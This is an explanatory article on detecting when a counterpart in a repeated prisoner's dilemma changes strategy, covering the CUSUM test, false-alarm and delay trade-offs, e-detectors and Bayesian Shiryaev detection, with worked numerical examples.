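# Detecting a Change in Another Agent's Behaviour: Detection Delay Against False Alarms

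## Noise, learning and switching in repeated dealings

Change detection is the branch of statistics that uses a stream of observations to detect when the process producing them has changed. Factories use it to catch machines that have slipped out of adjustment. The same problem arises between agents who deal with each other repeatedly, such as firms that share a market, states that have signed an arms agreement, or computer programs that trade. One party mostly cooperates but occasionally doesn't, and the other has to judge from a noisy record whether a departure was an accident or the start of a different policy. Much of the literature calls the party being judged the "opponent", even where both could gain a good deal from cooperating, so "counterpart" is a more neutral word.

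An agent that mistakes an accident for betrayal may ruin a working relationship, while one that waits for certainty keeps losing to a counterpart that has turned against it. In repeated dealings, an agent must therefore decide what counts as a change, how much evidence to require before declaring one, and how to respond when it does. These decisions depend on each other. An agent that responds to an alarm by asking for an explanation can tolerate more false alarms than one that ends the relationship.

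### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual model for such dealings is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

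Repetition matters because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. This deterrent works best when nobody knows which round is the last. If both players knew, each would defect in that round because no punishment could follow. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually assume that the game continues after each round with some fixed probability.

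The best-known strategy for repeated play is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but it copes badly with noise, meaning random errors in implementing a choice (Wu and Axelrod, 1995, *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). When two tit-for-tat players meet, a single accidental defection sets off a long run of alternating defections. In a long game, any steady error rate below one half, however small, lowers their average payoff to what they would get by choosing at random (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). With these payoffs, that is 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

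One remedy is generosity, which means leaving some defections unpunished. With these payoffs, the standard generous version of tit for tat forgives a third of them. Another remedy is to add contrition to a reciprocating strategy. The Pavlov strategy instead changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. All of these fix a response in advance, and none requires the player to judge whether the counterpart has changed its policy.

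As a running example, suppose a counterpart intends to cooperate in every round but defects by accident in 5% of them. After a real switch, meaning an abrupt change of strategy, it defects in 50%. For simplicity, each move is independent of the moves before it. A player who always cooperates earns an average of 2.85 points a round before the switch and 1.5 after it. A counterpart that began to defect every time could be detected within a few moves. One that defects half the time is harder to detect, and probably more realistic, because its behaviour still partly resembles the old pattern.

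### Three records that look alike

Below are three invented records of 25 rounds, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| What the counterpart is doing | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents only, 5% throughout | CCCCCCCCCC | CDCDC | CCCCCCCCCC |
| Learning: from round 11 the defection rate rises by 5 points a round until it reaches 50% | CCCCCCCCCC | CDCDC | CDCCDDCDCD |
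| A switch to 50% at round 11 | CCCCCCCCCC | CDCDC | DCDDCCDCDC |

Up to round 15 the records are identical. The accident-prone counterpart has a 0.2% chance of producing exactly the sequence in rounds 11 to 15, the learner 1.9% and the switcher 3.1%. Those five rounds alone are least likely to come from accidents, but accidents will produce something similar sooner or later. If 200 rounds are divided into forty blocks of five, a counterpart that defects only by accident has a 60% chance of defecting at least twice in one of the blocks. The next ten rounds are fairly good evidence that the first counterpart's defections were accidents. They do very little to distinguish the learner from the switcher, because by then both defect about half the time and the few rounds in which their behaviour differed substantially have passed.

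The second row shows learning drift, a gradual change in behaviour that comes from ordinary learning. A counterpart that learns from experience moves towards actions that have been rewarded, and those rewards depend on how the other player behaves. If its occasional defections go unanswered, it may defect more often without having adopted a new plan. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call this the moving-target problem, in which each agent's best response depends on what the others are doing, and the others are adapting too. They sort counterparts by how they adapt. Some do not adapt. Slow adapters change their strategy only by a small amount from one round to the next, while abrupt adapters can change it completely.

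Slow change also makes the record an unreliable guide to the present. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) illustrates this with a game of taking stones from a pile, in which a player tries strategies in practice games before choosing one. The opponent also sees what the strategy does in each trial, so a run of past wins can overstate the chance of winning the next game.

### Change points, false alarms and delay

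In the theory of quickest change detection, the change point is the unknown moment when the observations begin to follow a different probability distribution. In the third record it is round 11. The baseline is the distribution the observer treats as normal, here 5% defections. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no change of the kind sought has occurred, and the detection delay is the number of rounds between a real change and the alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes the aim as detecting the change as soon as possible, subject to a limit on false alarms.

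If a player is looking for switches, an alarm set off by learning drift is false, because the counterpart's behaviour has changed but not in the way sought. Whoever designs the test must also decide how large a departure is worth detecting. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) faced this choice in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, where they designed a test of whether players remain in equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They had to specify a minimum departure from equilibrium as the alternative, because if the departure could be arbitrarily small, the test might never reach a verdict. How a test treats drift depends on the same kind of choice and on the choice of baseline.

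Even when the kind of change is known, no rule based only on the record can eliminate both errors. Any sequence of moves that triggers an alarm could also come by accident from a counterpart that has not changed. At the 5% rate, the probability of five accidental defections in a row is about one in 3.2 million, which is tiny but not zero. A rule can therefore avoid all false alarms only by never raising an alarm, which makes its delay infinite.

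An observer can lower both risks by waiting. The figures below are for a player who watches a fixed number of rounds, knows that the counterpart followed one policy throughout, and then makes a single judgement, choosing the explanation that makes the record more probable.

| Rounds watched | Defections needed to declare a switch | Chance of accusing an unchanged counterpart | Chance of missing a real switch |
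|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Waiting twenty rounds gives a reliable verdict, but if the other agent really has switched, a cooperator loses about 27 points in that time. A stricter rule also delays detection. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, warns that trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes a long delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates the tradeoff with simulated measurements whose average shifts slightly at observation 500. One rule detects the shift 60 observations late, while a quicker rule raises a false alarm at observation 112.

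In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) describe how they handled this trade-off in a program they entered in a 2005 prisoner's dilemma competition, where 10% of moves went wrong. The program infers rules about the counterpart, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation". When a move breaks a rule, the program temporarily acts as though the rule still held and counts further violations. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a limit, the program concludes that the counterpart has changed.

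The limit has to allow for bad luck. In a 200-round game at that noise level, the chance of accidents in two consecutive rounds is 84%, in three 16% and in four 1.8%. At the 5% rate of the running example, two in a row still occur in about 38% of such games. Au and Nau tried several limits, and the version that performed best, with a limit of 4, came third among 165 programs. A larger limit would have made the program slower to adapt to real changes. They accepted some delay because, in their experience, cooperation was hard to restore once both players had begun to defect. They also thought it would be better to collect the evidence using statistical hypothesis testing, since a bare count gives every violation the same weight.

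Information from outside the record of moves can sometimes show sooner whether the other agent's behaviour has changed. Au and Nau retell a British officer's story from the First World War trenches, in which a salvo landed during a quiet spell and a German soldier climbed onto the parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. In their reading, the apology convinced the British because it fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then.

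### What one move is worth as evidence

The log-likelihood ratio is a better measure than a count. A move's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the assumed change to its probability before. In the example, a defection has a probability of 0.50 after a switch and 0.05 before, so its score is ln 10 = 2.30. A cooperation has a probability of 0.50 after and 0.95 before, so its score is ln 0.53 = −0.64.

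Cooperation is evidence against a switch, but it is weaker evidence than a defection is for one, because a loyal counterpart rarely defects while even a disloyal one cooperates half the time. A single defection outweighs three cooperations but not four.

The probabilities of independent moves multiply, so their logarithms add. The sequence CDCDC scores −0.64 + 2.30 − 0.64 + 2.30 − 0.64 = 2.68, so a switch at round 11 makes the sequence e^2.68 ≈ 14.6 times as probable as accidents do. The odds that a switch has happened also depend on how often counterparts switch, so they are not necessarily 14.6 to 1.

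By round 25, the total has fallen to −3.74 for the accident-prone counterpart. It has reached 10.98 for each of the other two, because both records have seven defections and eight cooperations after round 10. The ratio only compares a 5% defection rate with a 50% rate, so it can show that the old pattern no longer fits but not whether the counterpart switched or drifted. It also requires a starting round. Round 11 was known here, but a real observer does not know when the change happened, or whether it happened at all.

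### Why a fresh test every round accuses everyone

An ordinary significance test computes the probability, called the p-value, of a record at least as bad as the one observed if nothing had changed. It signals a change when the p-value is 5% or less. If the test is run once, at a time fixed in advance, it wrongly flags at most one unchanged counterpart in twenty. This limit does not cover running the test after each round.

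Applying the test every round creates a new chance of a false alarm each time. The crudest version looks only at the latest move. In the example, an accidental defection has a probability of exactly 5%, so this version raises an alarm at every defection. If the counterpart hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% within 14 rounds and 95% within 60.

Testing the whole record so far raises fewer false alarms, because one new move changes a long record only a little. A player testing at the 5% level then accuses the counterpart after one defection in round 1, a total of two in rounds 2 to 7, or a total of three in rounds 8 to 16. Even so, a player who checks after every round will have accused 10% of unchanged counterparts by round 16, twice the nominal rate, and the share keeps rising after that.

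Repeatedly testing data as they accumulate raises the false-positive rate. Medical statisticians worked this out decades ago, because doctors want to look at a trial's results before it ends. In 1974 Klim McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a rate of 37.6% after 100 looks in a simulated comparison of two groups of pupils. Tests designed for continuous inspection stayed near 2% on the same schedule.

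With no limit on the number of looks, stopping the first time the p-value drops below a fixed level has a false-positive rate of 100%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note this in *Always Valid Inference*, which concerns companies that watch live results while they compare two versions of a web page. The share of accidental defections does settle towards 5% as the record grows, but the test's threshold also approaches 5%. The gap between the observed share and 5%, measured against the variation that chance allows at that length, keeps fluctuating and will cross any fixed line given enough rounds. Using a level of 1% instead of 5% therefore only delays a false accusation.

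McPherson's remedy was a stricter significance level matched to the planned number of looks. Testing at 1.07% at each of ten looks, for example, keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This suits a trial with a protocol and an end date, but players in a repeated game have neither. Gauthier and colleagues liken re-running a fixed test on a growing record of play to p-hacking, the practice of searching data until something looks significant. A player with no known last round needs a rule designed for continual checking. E. S. Page proposed one in 1954 that keeps a running sum of the scores described above and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

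## The CUSUM test and the price of fewer false alarms

Page devised his test for factory inspection, where an inspector samples articles from a production line and has to decide when to stop the machine and repair it. The control charts that Walter Shewhart developed for this job in the 1920s and 1930s judge each measurement by itself. *Quickest Change Detection* notes that this keeps the procedure simple but can make it unacceptably slow to detect small changes, because the charts ignore all earlier measurements. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, condenses the earlier measurements into a single number.

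### Page's running sum

The player keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero. After each move the player adds the move's log-likelihood ratio, and if the result is negative, resets it to zero:

S = max(0, S + log-likelihood ratio)

The player declares a change the first time S reaches a threshold h. In the running example, a defection adds 2.30 to S and a cooperation subtracts 0.64. Suppose h is ln 1,000, or 6.91, and the counterpart plays D C D D C D.

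| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | D | C | D | D | C | D |
| Score | +2.30 | −0.64 | +2.30 | +2.30 | −0.64 | +2.30 |
| Running sum S | 2.30 | 1.66 | 3.96 | 6.27 | 5.62 | 7.93 |

The alarm comes in round six. Each cooperation lowers the sum but does not erase what the defections have added, whereas in Au and Nau's count it would have. Three defections in a row would have reached the threshold exactly, because each multiplies the odds in favour of a switch by ten.

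The same test can be run on the three 25-round records from the previous section. In the accident-prone record, the sum peaks at 3.96 in round 14 and returns to zero by round 21. In the record with a switch at round 11, it crosses the threshold in round 18, the eighth round of the new policy. In the learner's record, it crosses in round 21. A CUSUM built for a switch will therefore also respond to learning drift that goes far enough, and the alarm looks the same in both cases.

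### What the reset does

Before any change, the average score per round is 0.05 × 2.30 − 0.95 × 0.64 = −0.49. After 100 loyal rounds, a sum without a reset would be about −49. If the counterpart then switched, the sum would rise by 0.83 a round on average and take about 60 rounds to return to zero. The reset removes this lag, so a counterpart cannot delay detection of its defections by first cooperating for a long time.

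Equivalently, S is the largest total of the scores from any one round to the present, or zero if all these totals are negative. The CUSUM therefore handles the unknown change point by trying every possible starting round and keeping the one most favourable to a change, and the recursion does this without storing the record. The first round after S was last zero is a rough estimate of the change point. In the third record this estimate is round 12, one round late, because the counterpart happened to cooperate in the first round of its new policy.

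A drawback of the reset is that a counterpart with a thousand loyal rounds faces the same threshold as a stranger. A player who thinks a long record makes a switch less likely can use Bayesian methods to include that belief in the test.

### How often the alarm is false

Page measured false alarms by the average run length, the expected number of rounds before an alarm when nothing has changed. A CUSUM with threshold h has an average run length of at least e^h. With h = 6.91, the first false alarm comes after at least 1,000 rounds on average.

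A betting argument, adapted from the proof in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), shows why a CUSUM with threshold h runs for at least e^h rounds on average before a false alarm. Suppose a gambler bets that the counterpart has switched. Each defection multiplies the gambler's money by 10 (0.50/0.05), and each cooperation multiplies it by about 0.526 (0.50/0.95). If the counterpart hasn't changed, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (0.50/0.95) = 1. Now suppose the gambler opens a new account with one coin every round and keeps the old accounts running. After n rounds the gambler has paid in n coins, and because every bet is fair, the expected total is also n coins. If the gambler instead stops at a moment that depends on the record, the expected total still equals the expected number of rounds. The CUSUM raises its alarm when the largest account reaches e^h coins, so the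 total is then at least e^h, and the expected number of rounds must be at least e^h too.

The bound can be quite loose because it ignores the money in the other accounts and the amount by which the largest one overshoots the threshold. In the running example with h = 6.91, the bound e^h is about 1,000 rounds, but adding up the possible paths of the sum gives a true average run length of about 4,800. A player content with 1,000 could set a lower threshold and detect switches slightly sooner, but would have to find that threshold by calculation or simulation rather than from e^h.

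### How late the alarm is

After a switch to 50%, the average score per round is 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K. Evidence accumulates at this rate, so a sum that starts at zero needs about h/K = 6.91/0.83 = 8.3 rounds to reach h.

This is only a first-order approximation. The final defection usually carries the sum past the threshold, which lengthens the true delay, while resets in the first few rounds shorten it. Here the two effects nearly cancel, and the exact average is 8.4 rounds. The delay varies considerably from case to case. A switched counterpart has a one in sixteen chance of cooperating in all of its first four rounds, and if it does, the player gets no evidence of the switch in that time.

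### Lorden, Moustakides and the worst case

A different rule might detect switches sooner than CUSUM with the same average run length. Whether it does depends on which delay we compare, because the delay varies with when the change comes and what the record looked like just before it. *Beyond boundaries* explains that no rule has the shortest expected delay for every possible change point.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst-case delay, the largest expected delay over every possible change point and every possible record up to that point. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this as the longest average delay, guaranteed however the observations behaved before the change. Lorden's problem is to minimise this delay among all rules whose average run length is at least a chosen figure, γ.

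The CUSUM takes longest to detect a change that comes when S is at zero, because S is never below zero and a higher S is already closer to the threshold. S also starts at zero, so the worst-case delay is the same as the delay when the counterpart has switched from the first round. In the running example, this is 8.4 rounds.

Lorden proved that when γ is large, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below ln γ divided by K, and that the CUSUM achieves this. The reason for the lower limit is easier to see in a later proof by Tze Leung Lai, which *Quickest Change Detection* sketches. Suppose a rule has a run length of 1,000 and catches nearly every switch within five rounds. Five rounds after a switch, the evidence averages 5 × 0.83 = 4.15, so the records that a switch typically produces are only about e^4.15, or 64, times as probable as they would be without one. A rule that responds to most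 of those records will also raise a false alarm in something like one five-round stretch in 64. But if the run length is 1,000, there must be some stretch of five rounds in which the chance of a false alarm is no more than about 5 in 1,000, or one in 200. A switch at the start of that stretch will usually go unnoticed for more than five rounds, which contradicts the assumption.

Lorden's result holds in the limit as false alarms become rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ, provided the threshold makes the run length equal to γ. His proof first finds a lower bound on any rule's worst-case delay by averaging over possible change points, giving weight only to the moments when the CUSUM stands at zero. The CUSUM attains this bound because its expected delay is the same from each of those moments. Minimising the average is then a problem of choosing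 when to stop. That choice depends only on the current value of S, and the best policy is to stop when S reaches a fixed level.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the player knows both distributions, the change happens once and lasts, and the observations are independent. Moves in a repeated game are rarely independent, because players respond to each other. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, raises the same difficulty about deployed language models, whose users adapt to previous answers, and suggests looking for changes in the distribution of behaviour given the past.

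The CUSUM can be extended by scoring each move using its probabilities before and after the change, given everything that came before the move. Suppose the counterpart plays tit for tat with a 5% error rate, and the change of interest is to defecting half the time whatever the player does. If the player has just defected, a loyal counterpart defects in reply with probability 95%. A defection then scores ln(0.50/0.95) = −0.64, which is evidence of loyalty. The guarantee of at least e^h rounds still holds. The approximation h/K also holds under some further conditions on the scores, with K now the long-run average score after the change.

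Lorden's criterion is also pessimistic. *Quickest Change Detection* reports an interpretation by Moustakides, in which an adversary chooses when the change happens. If the adversary can see the record, the resulting delay is Lorden's. If the adversary knows only how the test performs on average, the result is a milder measure that Moshe Pollak proposed in 1985. A counterpart in a repeated game sees the record, and one that also knew the test could wait until S was at zero to change its behaviour.

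Where there is no such adversary, another rule may be better. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raises an alarm when the total of all the gambler's accounts, rather than the largest account, reaches a threshold. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), earlier theoretical work found that the CUSUM is faster when the change comes at the beginning, while Shiryaev–Roberts has the shorter average delay when the change comes late.

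### The exchange rate

The guarantee on the run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Longer run lengths therefore add relatively little delay, but the amount depends on K. The table compares the blatant switch to 50% with a subtle one, in which the counterpart's defection rate rises only from 5% to 15%. For the subtle switch, a defection scores 1.10, a cooperation scores −0.11, and K is 0.070. The delays are the first-order values h/K.

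| Guaranteed average run length | Threshold h | Delay, switch to 50% (K = 0.83) | Delay, switch to 15% (K = 0.070) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 4.61 | 5.5 rounds | 66 rounds |
| 1,000 rounds | 6.91 | 8.3 rounds | 98 rounds |
| 10,000 rounds | 9.21 | 11 rounds | 131 rounds |

From each row to the next, the threshold rises by ln 10, or 2.30, and false alarms become ten times rarer. This adds about 3 rounds to the detection delay for the blatant switch and about 33 for the subtle one. A player who worries mainly about blatant switches can therefore make false accusations very rare with little extra delay. A small rise in the defection rate takes dozens of rounds to detect even with a test that allows frequent false alarms.

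The distributions of observations before and after the change determine how much extra delay is needed to make false alarms rarer. This holds for every detection rule, not only the CUSUM, because Lorden's lower bound on delay has the same form. Making a subtle switch easy to detect therefore requires more informative observations, not a cleverer statistic.

An agent can sometimes get more informative observations by changing its own behaviour. In *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, Banerjee, Liu and How (2016) studied agents whose environment, possibly including other players, changes without warning. They point out that K, the average evidence of a change per observation, depends on the agent's own policy, and that the actions with the highest reward may not reveal a change soonest. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who always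 cooperates cannot distinguish error-free tit for tat from unconditional cooperation, so K is zero and the delay is infinite at any threshold. Banerjee and colleagues proposed using two thresholds, which gave a higher reward in their numerical tests than standard detection with one.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, built a version of the CUSUM into a learning agent. The agent uses the statistic to decide whether to keep its current policy, return to one it learned earlier, or start learning a new one. A false alarm makes the agent change policy unnecessarily, and during a delay it loses reward by following the old policy in the new conditions.

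### When the rates are unknown

So far we have assumed that the player knows both defection rates. In practice the rate after a switch is harder to know, because the switch hasn't happened yet.

A wrong guess about the defection rate after the change does the most harm when it is too high. The CUSUM in the running example, designed for a switch to 50%, has an average score of zero when the counterpart defects in 21.8% of rounds. If the counterpart switches to 15% instead, the sum falls on average, and the alarm goes off only after a chance cluster of defections. With h = 6.91 this takes about 120 rounds on average. Raising the threshold by another 2.30 roughly doubles that delay, whereas above the 21.8% break-even rate it would add a fixed number of rounds. A guess that is too low does less harm. A CUSUM designed for 15% detects a switch to 50% in about 14 rounds, compared with 8.3 for the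 one designed for 50%. If the player has to choose a single alternative, the smallest change that matters is therefore usually a safer choice than the most likely one.

The generalised likelihood ratio test doesn't require the player to choose a new rate in advance. In each round it considers every possible change point and every possible new rate, and uses the pair that fits the record best. Lorden showed that with a suitable threshold this test is as good to first order as a CUSUM that knows the new rate, whatever that rate is. However, the best-fitting explanation always looks somewhat better than it should, so the test needs a higher threshold, which delays detection. If the player considers every rate of 15% and above and wants a guaranteed run length of 1,000, Lorden's bound, as *Beyond boundaries* gives it, requires a threshold of about 12.1 instead of 6.91. This would raise the delay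 for a switch to 50% from 8.3 rounds to about 14.5. *Beyond boundaries* describes the bound as usually too pessimistic, so a smaller increase will often be enough, though without the same guarantee. The test also has no simple recursion, so the player must keep the record or at least a recent window of it.

Averaging is often simpler than searching. The gambler can split each new coin equally between a bet on a switch to 50% and a bet on a switch to 15%, and let the two halves grow separately. The alarm sounds when their combined value reaches 1,000, which happens no later than when either bet alone would have turned a whole coin into 2,000. The effective threshold rises by ln 2, or 0.69, which adds less than one round to the delay for the blatant switch and about ten rounds for the subtle one. The run-length guarantee still holds, because a mixture of fair bets is fair. Shin and colleagues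 use larger mixtures and let the number of bets grow slowly as the record gets longer.

Not knowing the normal accident rate is a more serious problem, because the guarantee on false alarms depends on it. If accidents happen in 10% of rounds but the player assumes 5%, the CUSUM in the running example raises a false alarm about every 450 rounds on average, instead of about every 4,800. If the player assumes a rate that is too high, the test takes longer to detect a change.

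Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, designed a test for yes/no events that doesn't require knowing the rate before or after the change. After each observation, it splits the record at every possible point and compares the proportions of events in the two parts with Fisher's exact test. Fisher's test treats the total number of events as fixed and uses only how they are divided between the two parts, so it doesn't need the underlying rate. The alarm is triggered when the largest of the resulting statistics, after some smoothing, passes a threshold computed by simulating a million sequences. They chose thresholds for the least favourable rate, 50%. At lower rates, false alarms are rarer than intended. With a target run length of 500, they measured about 620 to 640 at a rate of 5%.

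They then compared its average delay with that of two CUSUMs, one given the exact rates and the other given rates that were both ten percentage points too high. All three tests had a target run length of 500. The figures for the new test are for the heavier of the two smoothing settings they tried.

| True change in the event rate | CUSUM with the correct rates | Ross and colleagues' test, change at observation 300 | Same test, change at observation 50 | CUSUM with both rates 10 points too high |
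|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 44 | 56 | 163 | 497 |
| 10% to 30% | 19 | 21 | 42 | 71 |
| 10% to 50% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 16.6 |

With 300 observations to learn from, not knowing the rates slows detection only a little. With only 50, it still slows detection little for the large change but a great deal for the small one, because the player's estimate of the normal rate is not yet accurate enough. The last column shows 497 because that CUSUM treated 20% as the normal rate, so when the rate rose to 20% it raised alarms only as often as it raises false ones.

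For a player in a repeated game, an early switch is therefore hard to detect for a reason unrelated to the threshold. The comparison tests only one kind of wrong assumption, in which both assumed rates are too high. If they had been too low, the CUSUM would have detected changes sooner but raised more false alarms than its target allowed.

### How often, or ever at all

An average run length limits how often false alarms happen, but if the game goes on for long enough, a CUSUM is still certain to raise one against a loyal counterpart, because accidents will eventually cluster. The first false alarm can also come much earlier than the average. With a true average run length of 4,800 rounds, the chance of a false alarm in a game of 200 rounds is about 4%. If the true average were only the guaranteed 1,000, the chance would be about 18%.

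A player who would end the relationship at the first alarm may want a stronger guarantee, that the chance of ever accusing a loyal counterpart is at most, say, 5%. An e-process can provide this. It is a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value, as long as nothing has changed, is at most 1 whenever the player decides to stop. The gambler's first account, opened with one coin in round 1, is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance of an e-process ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A player who accuses the counterpart only when the account reaches 20 coins will therefore wrongly accuse at most 5% of loyal counterparts, even when checking after every round forever, whereas a player using the repeated significance test in the previous section would eventually accuse all of them.

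The definition is also less restrictive than a likelihood ratio for two known rates. In the running example, the account's expected growth is zero if the accident rate is 5% and negative if it is lower. The guarantee therefore covers any counterpart whose chance of defecting never exceeds 5%, even if that chance varies from round to round or depends on what has happened so far. The CUSUM's run-length guarantee covers these counterparts for the same reason.

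A single e-process is slow to detect late changes, however. After 100 loyal rounds the first account is almost empty, and it would take about 60 rounds of the new policy to refill it. Page's reset solves this problem, and Shin and colleagues solve it the same way, by starting a new e-process in every round. They call the combined statistic an e-detector. Its defining property is that, while nothing has changed, its expected value at stopping is at most the expected number of rounds played. Stopping when it reaches 1/α therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, by the argument about the gambler's coins.

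The CUSUM is the largest of the accounts, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is their sum. On the record D C D D C D, the largest account holds 10, 5.3, 53, 526, 277 and 2,770 coins after successive rounds, and the sum is 10, 5.8, 68, 689, 363 and 3,641. Both pass 1,000 in round six. The sum is never smaller than the largest account, so at the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM, and the guarantee is the same. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when the player knows too little about normal behaviour to calculate a tighter threshold for the CUSUM.

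Their main example was to detect an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from the point difference in each game, without assuming a particular distribution for it. They specified only that the average difference was at most −1 before the change and more than 1 after it, and that no difference exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the e-detector signalled a change during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

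An e-detector can also provide the stronger guarantee, that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Instead of putting one coin into every new account, the gambler divides a single coin among all the accounts that will ever be opened, so the stakes add up to no more than 1. The total is then an e-process, and the guarantee follows from Ville's inequality. But accounts opened later start with less money, so they must grow by more to trigger the alarm.

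For instance, the gambler could put 1/2 of the coin into the first account, 1/6 into the second, 1/12 into the third and 1/(n(n + 1)) into the nth. With α at 5%, the first-order delay for the blatant switch is about 9 rounds if it happens in round 10, 15 rounds if it happens in round 100 and 20 rounds if it happens in round 1,000. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the switch, so no worst-case delay can be guaranteed.

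## Bayesian detection and the expected rate of change

The CUSUM takes no account of how often counterparts switch, so a thousand loyal rounds do not make it slower to raise an alarm. With a Bayesian detector, the player chooses a hazard rate, the assumed probability that a change happens in each round, and after every move calculates the probability that the change has already happened.

### Shiryaev's rule

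The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved this version of the problem in work that *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) dates to 1961, 1963 and 1978. He gave the change point a geometric distribution, which follows from a constant hazard rate. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) sets the loss at one unit for a false alarm and a smaller amount c for each observation after the change. Shiryaev proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is to stop as soon as the posterior probability of a change, meaning its probability given the record so far, reaches a fixed level.

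The calculation is easiest with odds. Let R be the probability that the counterpart has switched divided by the probability that it hasn't. After each move,

R = (previous R + hazard) × likelihood ratio / (1 − hazard)

The counterpart may have switched just before the move, so the update first shifts a small share of the probability, set by the hazard, from "not yet" to "already". In terms of the odds that the switch has happened, this means adding the hazard and dividing by 1 − hazard. The update then multiplies the odds by the move's likelihood ratio, which in the running example is 10 for a defection and 0.526 for a cooperation.

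Suppose the player is sure that the counterpart is loyal at first, so R starts at 0, and the counterpart then defects three times in a row. With a hazard of 1 in 100, R becomes 0.01 × 10/0.99 = 0.10 after the first defection, 1.12 after the second and 11.4 after the third. Odds of 11.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 92%. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000, R reaches only 1.11 after the third defection, a probability of 53%.

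| Assumed hazard per round | After 1 defection | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 93% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 53% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 53% |

Each tenfold cut in the hazard costs one more defection, because a defection here happens to multiply the odds by ten.

R never returns to zero once play has begun. During a long spell of cooperation with a hazard of 1 in 100, it settles at about 0.011, where the evidence from each cooperation offsets the new chance of a switch. Three defections after such a spell bring the probability of a switch to 96% rather than 92%, since the switch may have come during the last few cooperative rounds. But R settles within about ten rounds, so with a constant hazard the player trusts the other agent no more after a thousand cooperative rounds than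 after ten. To give more credit for a longer record, the player needs a hazard that falls as the record grows.

### A suspicious prior is a low threshold

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) shows that if the player raises an alarm when the posterior probability that the change has happened reaches 1 − α, the chance that the alarm comes before the change is at most α. With a 95% threshold, for example, at most 5% of alarms are premature if the prior is right.

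This limit is an average over all the change points the prior allows, while the guarantees in the previous section hold for a counterpart that never changes. The two approaches still use almost the same statistic. When the hazard is small, R is close to the hazard multiplied by the Shiryaev–Roberts sum, the total in all the gambler's accounts. On the record D C D D C D, the accounts held 3,641 coins after round six. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000, the product is 3.641 and R is 3.66.

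Stopping at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, is therefore about the same as stopping when the accounts hold 19 divided by the hazard. That is 1,900 coins for a hazard of 1 in 100 and 19,000 for 1 in 1,000. A player who assumes the lower hazard needs ten times as much evidence and takes about 2.8 rounds longer to detect the blatant switch to 50% defections. Two players who see the same moves and apply the same 95% standard can disagree about whether the counterpart has changed, because one of them assumed a higher hazard.

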